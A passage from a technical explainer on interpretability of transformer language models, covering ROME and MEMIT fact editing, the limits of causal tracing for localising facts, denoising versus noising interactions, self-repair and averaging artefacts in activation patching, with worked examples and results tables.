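To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues changed the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of an MLP as a memory that turns a key, which identifies the subject, into a value, which contains the fact. To insert a new fact, it replaces the matrix $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \text{where } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

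The key $k_*$ is the MLP's internal activation at the last subject token, averaged over texts with different random openings. The value $v_*$ is an MLP output optimised to make the model predict the new answer. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes typical keys and helps keep other associations intact. The vector $\Lambda$ is the one that satisfies the second equation.

ROME was very effective at inserting false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table compares it with fine-tuning one layer of GPT-2 XL, using 7,500 test edits. The first two columns of results give the share of cases in which the new answer was more likely than the old one. The last column gives the share in which the old answer remained more likely for similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed.

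| Model | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Meng and colleagues also repeated the edit at each combination of layer and token. It worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers and generalised best at layer 18, close to the tracing peak. These edits provide evidence about the weights, which no heatmap can do. The results show that a middle-layer MLP can hold a new association that survives paraphrasing and mostly doesn't affect similar subjects.

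Changing a network's answer by editing an MLP doesn't show that the MLP stored the old association. In network A, the MLP in layer 3 stores nothing, but an experimenter could edit it to remove "Paris" and add "Berlin" whenever the state at S2 contains the Eiffel Tower. The network would then answer "Berlin", even though this MLP had no part in producing the old answer.

An edit at the peak can succeed even in network B. Suppose an experimenter rewrites the idle MLP in layer 2 to replace the Eiffel Tower's identity with the Brandenburg Gate's. The unchanged lookup in layer 5 then produces "Berlin". The edit would generalise to paraphrases and leave answers about other landmarks unchanged, so it would pass both of those tests. It would fail on other questions about the Eiffel Tower, such as its height, because the network would answer about the gate instead. ROME discourages this kind of crude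 swap by penalising changes to what the model predicts after "[subject] is a".

Optimisation is another reason for caution. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They began with the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best allowed linear classifiers to tell true answers from false ones. A standard intervention on these heads made the model more truthful, but the same kind of intervention on random heads often had no noticeable effect.

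The difference largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch optimised the intervention for each set of heads. Random sets were then often as good as the selected one, and both matched fine-tuning across the model. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective. They conclude that a successful edit gives little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour.

The result doesn't refute the storage hypothesis for facts, because truthfulness is a much broader target than the location of one building, and ROME edits an MLP. But ROME also optimises the vector it inserts, so the comparison with other layers and tokens is better evidence than the near-perfect success rate at one layer.

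### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether the tracing result for a particular fact predicts where to edit that fact. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. For each one they traced the MLP outputs in windows of five layers and took the largest normalised effect over all tokens at each layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers, and measured success as a fraction of the largest possible rise in that answer's probability:

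$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. If editing worked best where tracing had located the fact, the correlation would be positive. A regression over all the edits gave the following results.

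| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Edited layer and tracing effect | 94.8% |

Once the layer was known, tracing added only 0.1 percentage points. ROME could edit many facts even though their peaks were outside the layers that editors normally change.

ROME hardly ever failed. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. Scores within most layers therefore varied too little for tracing to predict much, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at layer 28. However, Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they measured success with paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, or a localisation method that sets activations to zero. A ceiling effect in the rewrite score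 is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

They also considered that inserting a false answer might be the wrong task to compare with tracing. They tried four other tasks:

- making the model give the answer it had produced when noise obscured the subject
- erasing the true answer
- making the true answer more likely
- making the model give the true answer even when noise obscures the subject

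The last, called Fact Forcing, most resembles tracing, since both start from a noisy subject and try to recover the true answer. It was the only task in which tracing helped noticeably. With fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing explained about 3% more of the variance than the layer alone, compared with at most about 1.5% in the other experiments. The improvement was statistically significant, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

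Hase and colleagues see causal tracing and editing as addressing different questions, with different answers. Tracing shows where states carry factual information during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights best alters the model's output. They therefore don't conclude that tracing is useless. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have accumulated, and write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The rewritten layer 3 of network A is a simple case.

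This reading makes it hard to treat a peak and a successful edit as confirming each other. If the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, then tracing often identifies the wrong layer. If the two places can differ, a successful edit doesn't confirm that the peak shows where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues still describe the tracing peak as the place where a fact is stored, although their own distinction supports only the weaker claim that states there carry information about the fact.

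Their results are compatible with the averages that Meng and colleagues found. Over a large set of facts, tracing effects and editing success can both be highest on average in the early-to-middle layers, even if a fact whose tracing effect peaks later is no easier to edit in a later layer.

### Is it knowledge?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, agree with Hase and colleagues about the traces, and find that the division between an early MLP site and a late attention site is unstable. But they object to the pessimistic conclusion that a better mechanistic understanding may not always help to change a model's behaviour. They attribute the problem to metaphors about knowledge and to an understanding limited to MLPs. They expect a mechanistic account of the whole circuit, including attention, to lead to better control of what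 models do.

Their main evidence is that ROME's edits don't extend to statements with the same meaning. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But when the sentence began with "Ottawa", it still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada, and it still described Rome as the capital of Italy. Another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". On larger test sets, ROME changed the edited statement in at least 96% of cases, but it scored much lower on reversed statements and synonyms.

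Niu and colleagues also found that the same editing methods can change grammar, such as whether a verb is singular or plural. They argue that MLPs store "token expression patterns", which link particular words to particular continuations, and that these patterns don't count as knowledge.

This is a good argument against saying that ROME changes what a model believes about Canada, but a weaker one about where the fact is stored. Meng and colleagues had already written that their edits work in one direction, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and the reverse statement need separate edits. Ordinary training can also leave a model able to retrieve a fact in only one direction, which is known as the reversal curse. Weights can still store a one-way association, and whether to call it knowledge is a matter of definition that patching experiments cannot settle.

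### Do newer models have the same peak?

The early MLP peak appears in models other than GPT-2. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found it in LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, and in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing left to right. Editing also worked best at the last subject token. But the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the tracing peak, so the researchers chose each model's layers by measuring edits directly.

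*Too Late to Recall* (2025) tests the recall hypothesis in models that accept images. The language models in the study had important early sites at the tokens that name an entity and later sites at the end of the prompt. The image models built from them had only the later sites. The researchers suspected that information from an image bypasses the early MLPs that would normally recall facts. To test this, they patched MLP outputs from the language models into early layers of the image models and measured how much factual recall recovered. This tests the hypothesis more directly than another heatmap of the same language model would. Recovery would not show whether the outputs contain the facts themselves or a better representation of the entity.

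The pattern is less clear for attention. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs generally had the largest effect at the last subject token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention also had high peaks. They then froze the layers where each module's effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared.

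| Model | Drop after freezing MLPs | Drop after freezing attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

The Qwen-based models had an attention peak, but freezing that attention had little effect. Choe and colleagues argue that freezing doesn't suppress attention properly, because information can take other routes. They then set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the 50 top-ranked tokens were related to the subject. Disabling early attention in the Qwen-based models greatly reduced that number. They conclude that these models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention layers.

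The experiments also fit a simpler account, in which early attention in Qwen assembles the subject's name for later MLPs to use. In network A, the layer 1 attention only copies a word and stores nothing about Paris, but restoring its output gives a value of 1 when only "Eiffel" differs between the prompts, and disabling it breaks the answer. If early attention in Qwen plays a similar role, freezing it would have little effect on a restored state that already contained the whole name, while freezing the MLPs would have a large effect.

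*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes early attention as gathering the subject's name during factual recall. The first tracing paper had also reported stronger early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and considered both storage and name-gathering as explanations. Testing single-token subjects would help separate the two, because these subjects have no earlier part of the name to gather.

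*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* also weakens the claim that one layer alone stores a fact. In GPT-J, freezing the MLPs made a large difference up to about layer 8, and the researchers selected layers 3 to 8 as a group. They reasoned from the structure of the residual stream, in which the state at the last subject token after layer $L$ is

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a^{(l)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^{(l)}$$

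Each MLP output $m^{(l)}$ is one term in a sum that later attention reads. The editing method MEMIT therefore spreads a new fact over a group of layers. Given this sum, the claim that a single layer stores a fact is an extra assumption that needs its own evidence, although the sum doesn't prove that every MLP in the group stores part of every fact.

### Wording that fits the evidence

Some recent papers still treat causal tracing results as evidence of where facts are stored. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, writes that causal tracing "pinpointed" middle-layer MLPs as "the primary site of factual knowledge storage and retrieval". *Moir* (2026), a paper on editing facts, takes a tracing result to suggest "highly localized factual storage, favorable for precise editing", then edits the six neighbouring layers with the largest combined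 tracing effect. It also says that these MLP weights "do not store facts in isolation", which is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of "localized".

Tracing is a reasonable way to choose candidate layers, but showing that they are good places to edit requires comparing them with other layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) makes this comparison for Gemma-2-2B. It chose layers 3 to 10 because they had the largest gap between the effects of freezing MLPs and freezing attention, and it reports the results of 1,000 edits in each of eight candidate ranges.

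The statement "GPT-2 XL stores facts in its middle layers" combines several claims that need support from different experiments. The tracing result alone supports a narrower claim, that when noise obscures the subject, restoring the state at the last subject token after layer 15 recovers, on average, 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points of probability lost. The frozen-MLP test also shows that the effect of restoring an earlier state depends on later MLPs at the same token.

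A fair statement about the weights is "Editing a middle-layer MLP can change the model's answer, and on average this works best at the last subject token." A sentence about a particular fact should name the intervention instead of using the word "stored", as in "Restoring these MLP outputs at 'Needle' makes 'Seattle' more likely again after noise has obscured the name 'Space Needle'."

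## Why normalised effects are not shares of the computation

In the tracing experiment by Meng and colleagues, restoring a single state recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points of probability lost to noise, a normalised effect of 0.47. This means that the patch closed 47% of the gap, not that 47% of the recall happens in that state. Shares of the recall could not add up to more than 100%, but the effects of restoring each state separately can. Restoring only the state one layer later at the same token can recover about as much.

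The separate figures for MLP and attention outputs, 6.6 and 1.6 points, each come from restoring ten layers' outputs at once, and they need not add up to the effect of a single state. They look even more like a breakdown because their sum is 8.2.

### The cells of network A add up to 5 or to 7

With both subject words changed, network A's denoising grid has five cells with a value of 1: states 1 to 3 at S2, and states 4 and 5 at E. If these values were shares of the computation, they would add up to 500%. The network looks up the fact only once, but adding the cells counts the same information again at every layer it passes through.

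To make the noising grid, the experimenter copies states from "Brandenburg Gate stands in" into a run on "Eiffel Tower stands in". A cell is 1 if the logit difference falls from 4 to −4, and 0 if it stays at 4.

- At S1, patching state 0 turns the subject into "Brandenburg Tower", so the lookup fails and the cell is 1. The later states are 0 because attention in layer 1 has already read the clean embedding.
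- At S2, patching state 0 produces "Eiffel Gate", and the lookup fails again. State 1 brings in the whole corrupted subject, and states 2 and 3 bring in the fact about Berlin, so all four cells are 1. States 4 and 5 are 0, because attention in layer 4 has already copied the fact about Paris to E.
- At R, and at E up to state 3, the cells are 0, as in denoising.
- At E, states 4 and 5 contain the answer, so corrupting either one gives 1.

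| Position | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These cells add up to 7. The grid differs from the denoising grid only in the first column, where noising has two 1s and denoising has none. The effects in a single column don't always sum to 1 either. From state 1 on, every column sums to 1 in both grids, but only because one position carries everything the answer depends on. At state 0, two positions share that information, and the column sums to 0 in denoising and 2 in noising, even though patching all four embeddings together gives 1 in both directions.

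### Two inputs that are both needed, and two that can replace each other

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two simplest ways a component can depend on two others. In an AND circuit, the component works only if both inputs are intact, like the lookup in network A, which needs both subject words. In an OR circuit, either input is enough.

When the answer depends on two inputs and requires both (AND), each input scores 0 in denoising and 1 in noising, as network A's two subject embeddings do. When either input is enough (OR), each scores 1 in denoising, because restoring it restores the answer, and 0 in noising, because the other input still produces the answer.

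The table adds two other arrangements. In one, each input contributes half of the logit difference independently. In the other, A passes its information to B, which passes it to the output, just as the lookup in network A passes its information through attention in layer 4.

| Arrangement | Denoise A | Denoise B | Noise A | Noise B | Noise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
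| OR: either is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chain: A feeds B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only in the third row do the separate effects add up to the joint effect.

Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, so neither result can replace the other. Each AND input is necessary but not sufficient, while each OR input is sufficient but not necessary. A single percentage for A's contribution cannot express this difference.

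Late components also pass tests of sufficiency easily because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an activation copied from the clean run was computed from clean versions of everything before it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these arrangements in GPT-2 small. They searched for important connections between components, once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled a connection AND if it turned up only with noising, OR if it turned up only with denoising, and ADDER (the contributions add) if it turned up with both. Then they removed one or two connections leading into the same component and measured how far the output distribution moved. Removing two AND connections moved it about as much as removing one. Removing one OR connection moved it little. Removing two ADDER connections moved it much more than removing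 one.

This result follows partly from how the connections are labelled, since a connection counts as OR because noising missed it. The functions of the connected heads are more independent evidence. On the indirect object task, the OR connections into a component came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, while AND connections typically came from heads with different functions. This pattern is expected if heads connected by OR are interchangeable and heads connected by AND have to work together.

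### The interaction between a component and the rest of the model

Vaidyanathan and colleagues turned the difference between the two directions into a quantity that anyone can compute from four runs. Two are the unpatched clean and corrupted runs. The third is the corrupted run with one clean component (denoised), and the fourth is the clean run with one corrupted component (noised). With LD for the logit difference,

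$$\underbrace{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{noised}}}_{\text{noising effect}} = \underbrace{\text{LD}_{\text{denoised}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}_{\text{denoising effect}} + \text{INT}$$

$$\text{INT} = \text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{denoised}} - \text{LD}_{\text{noised}} + \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}$$

INT is the interaction. It is positive if the component matters more when everything else is clean, and negative if it matters less.

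Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. For an AND input, the denoised and noised runs both end at −4, so

$$\text{INT} = 4 - (-4) - (-4) + (-4) = 8$$

and the noising effect of 8 consists of a denoising effect of 0 and an interaction of 8. For an OR input, both patched runs end at 4, so

$$\text{INT} = 4 - 4 - 4 + (-4) = -8$$

and the noising effect is 8 − 8 = 0. Divided by the total effect, the interactions are 1 and −1. In network A, the two subject embeddings have an interaction of 1 and every other cell has 0.

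The same four runs show why a component has no natural share. Vaidyanathan and colleagues split the total effect into three parts: the component's denoising effect, the effect of cleaning up everything else while the component stays corrupted, and the interaction between the two. For an AND input the sum is 0 + 0 + 8, so the whole effect comes from the interaction. For an OR input it is 8 + 8 − 8. Any rule for dividing the interaction between the component and the rest of the model is a convention added after the experiment.

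Interactions are always possible in a transformer because the residual stream carries information past every component. Later layers then process the patched and unpatched information together, usually nonlinearly.

### What the two directions give in GPT-2

The interactions were large in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every attention head on the indirect object task, averaging over 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names. The table lists the effects for six of the heads, in units of logit difference.

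| Head | Role in the published circuit | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

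L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but ranks twelfth in noising. L9H6 ranks second in denoising and 142nd in noising, where its effect is negative, so a reader who saw only the noising results would think this name mover works against the right answer. L8H6 rises from 133rd in denoising to first in noising. In a corrupted run, steering the name movers has little effect because the name to be copied isn't there.

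The effects of the three name movers add up to 4.48 in denoising and 0.20 in noising. For all 26 heads in the published circuit, the effects add up to 3.51 in denoising and 5.66 in noising. Noising all 26 heads together lowers the logit difference by 4.75, which matches neither sum.

The effects of larger sets of heads are even less like shares. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 144 heads, by replacing their outputs with those from the corrupted prompt, the logit difference fell by 3.68. Ablating the circuit alone lowered it by 4.75, so the circuit's "share" of the heads' joint effect would be 129%. This can happen because the effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, because in that setting they push towards the wrong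 name.

The two directions disagree more on some tasks and models than on others. The rank correlation between the heads' denoising and noising effects was 0.996 on the grammar task in GPT-2 small, but 0.603 on a test of gender bias. It fell to 0.15 on the indirect object task with three unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, and to 0.10 on the task of completing a date range with a later year in GPT-2 XL. At 0.10, a head's place in one ranking is almost no help in predicting its place in the other.

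### Self-repair

One source of negative interactions is self-repair, in which later parts of the model make up for a removed component. Self-repair makes the component look less important in noising than its normal contribution would suggest.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For each layer, they compared the actual change in the top answer's logit with the layer's direct effect, which is the change that would follow if every later component kept its original output. In most layers the actual change was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because damage to one layer should also disturb later ones.

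Two responses accounted for the difference. When an attention layer was removed, a later one contributed more, and late MLPs pushed down the leading answer less than they normally do. For removed layers in the middle of the model, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that contributes 1 logit would have a noising effect of only about 0.3. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate like this from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

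*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the same phenomenon for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely. Some of it came from LayerNorm and involved no change in any other component's output. LayerNorm divides the model's final state by a measure of its size before the model converts that state into logits. Removing a head often makes the state smaller, so the division scales up everything that is left.

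Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head causes the rest to grow by 2%. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They first assumed that models repair themselves intentionally, but now caution that much of the effect may be a by-product of giving the model internal states that no real prompt would produce.

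Suppression heads produce another kind of repair. They lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted, so when the earlier heads stop promoting it, the suppression heads lower it less. *Copy Suppression* reports that in GPT-2 small, the two negative name movers account for 39% of the self-repair after the loss of the three name movers.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes on the indirect object task. They set the outputs of name-retrieving heads to zero and divided the resulting repair into weaker suppression, changes in all the other heads and MLPs, and the final normalisation. When they zeroed ten such heads in GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from weaker suppression and 0.51 from the other heads and MLPs.

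They then compared six Pythia models, a family trained on the same data in the same order. After losing 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the 410-million-parameter model recovered all of it and ended slightly above its original logit difference. The 12-billion-parameter model was still missing about 0.38 of the 0.5. They also tested the models with the heads that respond to the damage held at their clean outputs, so those heads could not adjust. The table gives results for four of the models.

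| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with responding heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 0.815 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.770 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 1.018 |

A negative fall means a rise. In the 410M model, these heads would seem hardly to matter in an experiment that only removed them, although they contribute about 0.8 logits on a clean run. Holding the responding heads fixed reveals most of the loss. The last column shows that the larger models also have heads that protect the answer, but the net repair in those models is smaller. So no standard correction, such as dividing every noising effect by 0.3, would recover the contributions.

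McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for the output lies with the layer that has the effect in the intact network or with the parts that compensate when that layer is removed. Patching can't settle this, because the two answers describe different situations. Noising measures the loss that remains after compensation. This shows what would happen if the component failed, but it can be far lower than the component's contribution to a normal run.

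### When effects nearly add up

None of this makes the numbers useless. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can be written as

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the logit difference as a function of the residual stream. If the two prompts are close, both changes are small and so is their product. If the later layers act almost linearly between the runs, the curvature is small. The interaction is exactly zero if either change is zero or the later layers are affine, which means linear apart from a constant.

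Effects in real models are often close enough to additive for practical purposes. Heimersheim and Nanda write that most patching effects are linear and additive when measured in logits. In Chen and colleagues' circuits, the ADDER connections contributed considerably more to the output than the AND and OR connections.

Models built as test cases can make the problem look smaller than it is, though. Researchers benchmark methods like patching on small transformers compiled from known programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 of these transformers, and in 99 of them the interaction was practically zero for every component-input pair. Passing such a benchmark therefore doesn't show that a method can handle the interactions in GPT-2.

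Even when the interaction is zero, the effects are not shares. In the chain from A to B, both inputs score 1 in both directions, so each has an interaction of 0, but their effects add up to 2. This sum counts the same information twice, as in the residual grid of network A, and that would happen even in a linear network.

Rankings of components are more reliable than percentages. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error in their measured effects rarely changes which ones belong in a circuit. If repair offsets 70% of an effect, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. *HydraHead* (2026) reasons similarly about attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to approximate the effects of all heads at once. It accepts the approximation for picking the top heads, but not for measuring the size of their effects.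 It also notes that removing heads one at a time underestimates the effects of heads that have backups.

The argument is weakest for components with strong backups and for those near the cut-off. L9H6 has the second-largest denoising effect in GPT-2 small, but its noising effect is too small to pass any plausible cut-off. Running both directions is a simple precaution. It doubles the number of patched runs but needs no new unpatched runs. Subtracting the normalised denoising grid from the normalised noising grid then gives the interaction for every cell. The further the interaction is from zero, the more the effect depends on the direction of the patch, so a claim about importance has to include the direction when the interaction is large.

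### Numbers that do add up

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) constructs shares that add up exactly to an attention head's total importance. It divides that importance among three inputs: the query and key, which determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it copies. It runs the head with every mixture of clean and corrupted inputs. Each input's share is then its Shapley value, which is how much the input adds when restored, averaged over all the orders in which the three could be restored.

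Averaging each input's effect over both orders of restoration can give the same shares for circuits that work differently. In the AND case, the first input restored adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each input averages 0.5. In the OR case, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each again averages 0.5. Two inputs that contribute half each also get 0.5. These shares are correct by definition, but they don't show that losing one input would remove the whole effect in the AND case, none of it in the OR case, and half of it in the third.

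Direct effects also add up to the logit difference, as long as the scale of the last normalisation stays fixed, because the final state is a sum of component outputs. But they measure only the last step of the computation. In network A, attention in layer 4 writes the answer at E, so it would have all of the direct effect, and the lookup in layer 2 would have none.

### Patching several components together

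A claim about a group of components needs an experiment on the group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the joint noising effect of two components is the sum of their separate effects plus a cross-interaction:

$$\text{effect}(A, B) = \text{effect}(A) + \text{effect}(B) + \text{cross}(A, B)$$

For the AND pair this gives 1 = 1 + 1 − 1, and for the OR pair 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. The signs are the reverse of those for the single-component interaction because we are now measuring how much one component matters after the other has been removed. With more than two components, every larger subset adds its own term.

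Cross-interactions of both signs occur in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads depend on earlier heads that detect the repeated name, and the cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of these earlier heads. For example, noising L8H6 lowers the logit difference by 1.214 and noising L5H5 lowers it by 1.082, but their cross-interaction is −0.503, so noising both lowers it by only 1.793. Two early MLPs show the opposite pattern on the date task. Ablating one lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating the other lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107. Each MLP partly compensates when the other is ablated, so testing them one at a time understates their combined effect.

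Joint patching can also correct a guess about which components replace each other. A head's interaction with the rest of the model doesn't identify those components. Four backup heads in the published circuit behave like name movers and have negative interactions, which suggests that they would matter more once the name movers were gone. Ablating the name movers barely changed the noising effects of three of the four, but it raised the noising effect of L10H2, a backup head with only a small interaction, from 0.05 to 0.31.

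The sign of a cross-interaction doesn't always identify an AND or an OR either. The negative name movers have positive cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads, as backups would, but they are not backups. Without L8H6, the harm done by L10H7 drops by half, from 1.25 to 0.62.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, propose replacing the single score with several. They measure how much restoring a component reduces the model's error when each possible combination of the other components is also restored, including none of them. The component's unique contribution is the smallest of these gains. Its redundancy is the gain from restoring it alone minus the smallest gain. Its synergy is the largest gain minus the gain from restoring it alone.

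| Arrangement | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

These three numbers distinguish circuits that have the same Shapley values. Aghilar and colleagues ran all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in GPT-2, and the method separated redundant backup heads from pairs that work together. One name mover, L9H6, had a negative unique contribution, so restoring it made the prediction worse in at least one context. This is consistent with the negative noising effect that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured for the same head.

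Testing every combination of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is impossible, because ten heads already have 1,024 combinations and each additional head doubles the number. Testing all pairs would take 10,296 joint patches, which is manageable for a small model but can miss effects that need three components. Aghilar and colleagues give the example of three binary inputs whose output says whether an odd number of them are 1. Knowing only two of the inputs doesn't help predict the output, and some established pairwise scores are zero for every pair. Researchers therefore have to choose a few groups to test, usually heads that seem to do the same job.

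### Patching a single path

Ordinary patching lets a changed activation affect everything after it. In path patching, only one later component receives the patched value, while all the others receive the original. This separates the effects of different routes, which a heatmap combines into one number.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two circuits that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the result. Suppose that, in the second circuit, A adds 1 to the logit difference and B responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing A then lowers the logit difference by only 0.3, because B's subtraction disappears too. Removing A only from its direct path to the output lowers the logit difference by 1, and removing A only from B's input raises it by 0.7. The ordinary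 result of 0.3 might make A look minor because B cancels most of A's strong direct effect.

Path patching also shows where two inputs meet, but the number of "important paths" depends on the direction of patching, as do the sums over network A's cells. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, denoising needs to restore only two paths, from "Nobel" to the head that copies it and from "Peace" to the neuron that responds to the pair, because the head then passes a clean signal to the neuron. In noising, a third path, from the head to the neuron, must also stay clean.

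Meng and colleagues' test with frozen MLPs works on the same principle, because it blocks every route from a restored state through the later MLPs at the subject. The 47% from the ordinary heatmap measures the combined effect of those routes and all the others.

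## When the averaged heatmap matches few individual prompts

The normalised effect of 0.47 that Meng and colleagues found at layer 15 comes from averages over 1,000 statements. If every statement had the same total effect, the averaged heatmap would look the same whether all 1,000 had values close to 0.47 or 470 had full restoration and 530 had none.

### How averaging creates patterns

Suppose the model's answer depends entirely on an MLP in layer 5 for half the prompts and on an MLP in layer 20 for the other half. On each prompt, restoring the output of the MLP that the answer depends on gives a score of 1, and restoring the other gives 0. The average heatmap then has two peaks of 0.5, which might suggest that the model processes every prompt in two steps. Prompts with different individual heatmaps could produce the same average.

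| What happens on single prompts | Values at layers 5 and 20 | Mean at layer 5 | Mean at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt depends on one of the layers | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every prompt depends equally on both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either layer is enough on half the prompts, and neither has an effect on the rest | 1 and 1, or 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model could also work like network A on some prompts and like network B on others. If the prompts were split equally between the two, the average MLP grid would have 0.5 at S2 in layer 2 and 0.5 at E in layer 5. The average residual grid would not reveal the mixture, because both networks have the same residual grid.

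Effects with opposite signs can cancel in the average. For example, suppose a hypothetical attention head copies whichever name comes first, and the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. Patching in the head's output from the clean prompt "Mary and John … John" favours "Mary", the right answer, and the normalised effect is 0.6. Patching in its output from "John and Mary … John" favours "John", the wrong answer, and the effect is −0.6. If the dataset has equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the mean is 0 and the head's cell is blank, even though the head has a large effect on every prompt.

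The mean of the absolute values would be 0.6, which would reveal the head. But random variation also raises that mean, because absolute values can't cancel, so it needs to be compared with the mean for patches from unrelated prompts. Separate maps for the two name orders would be clearer.

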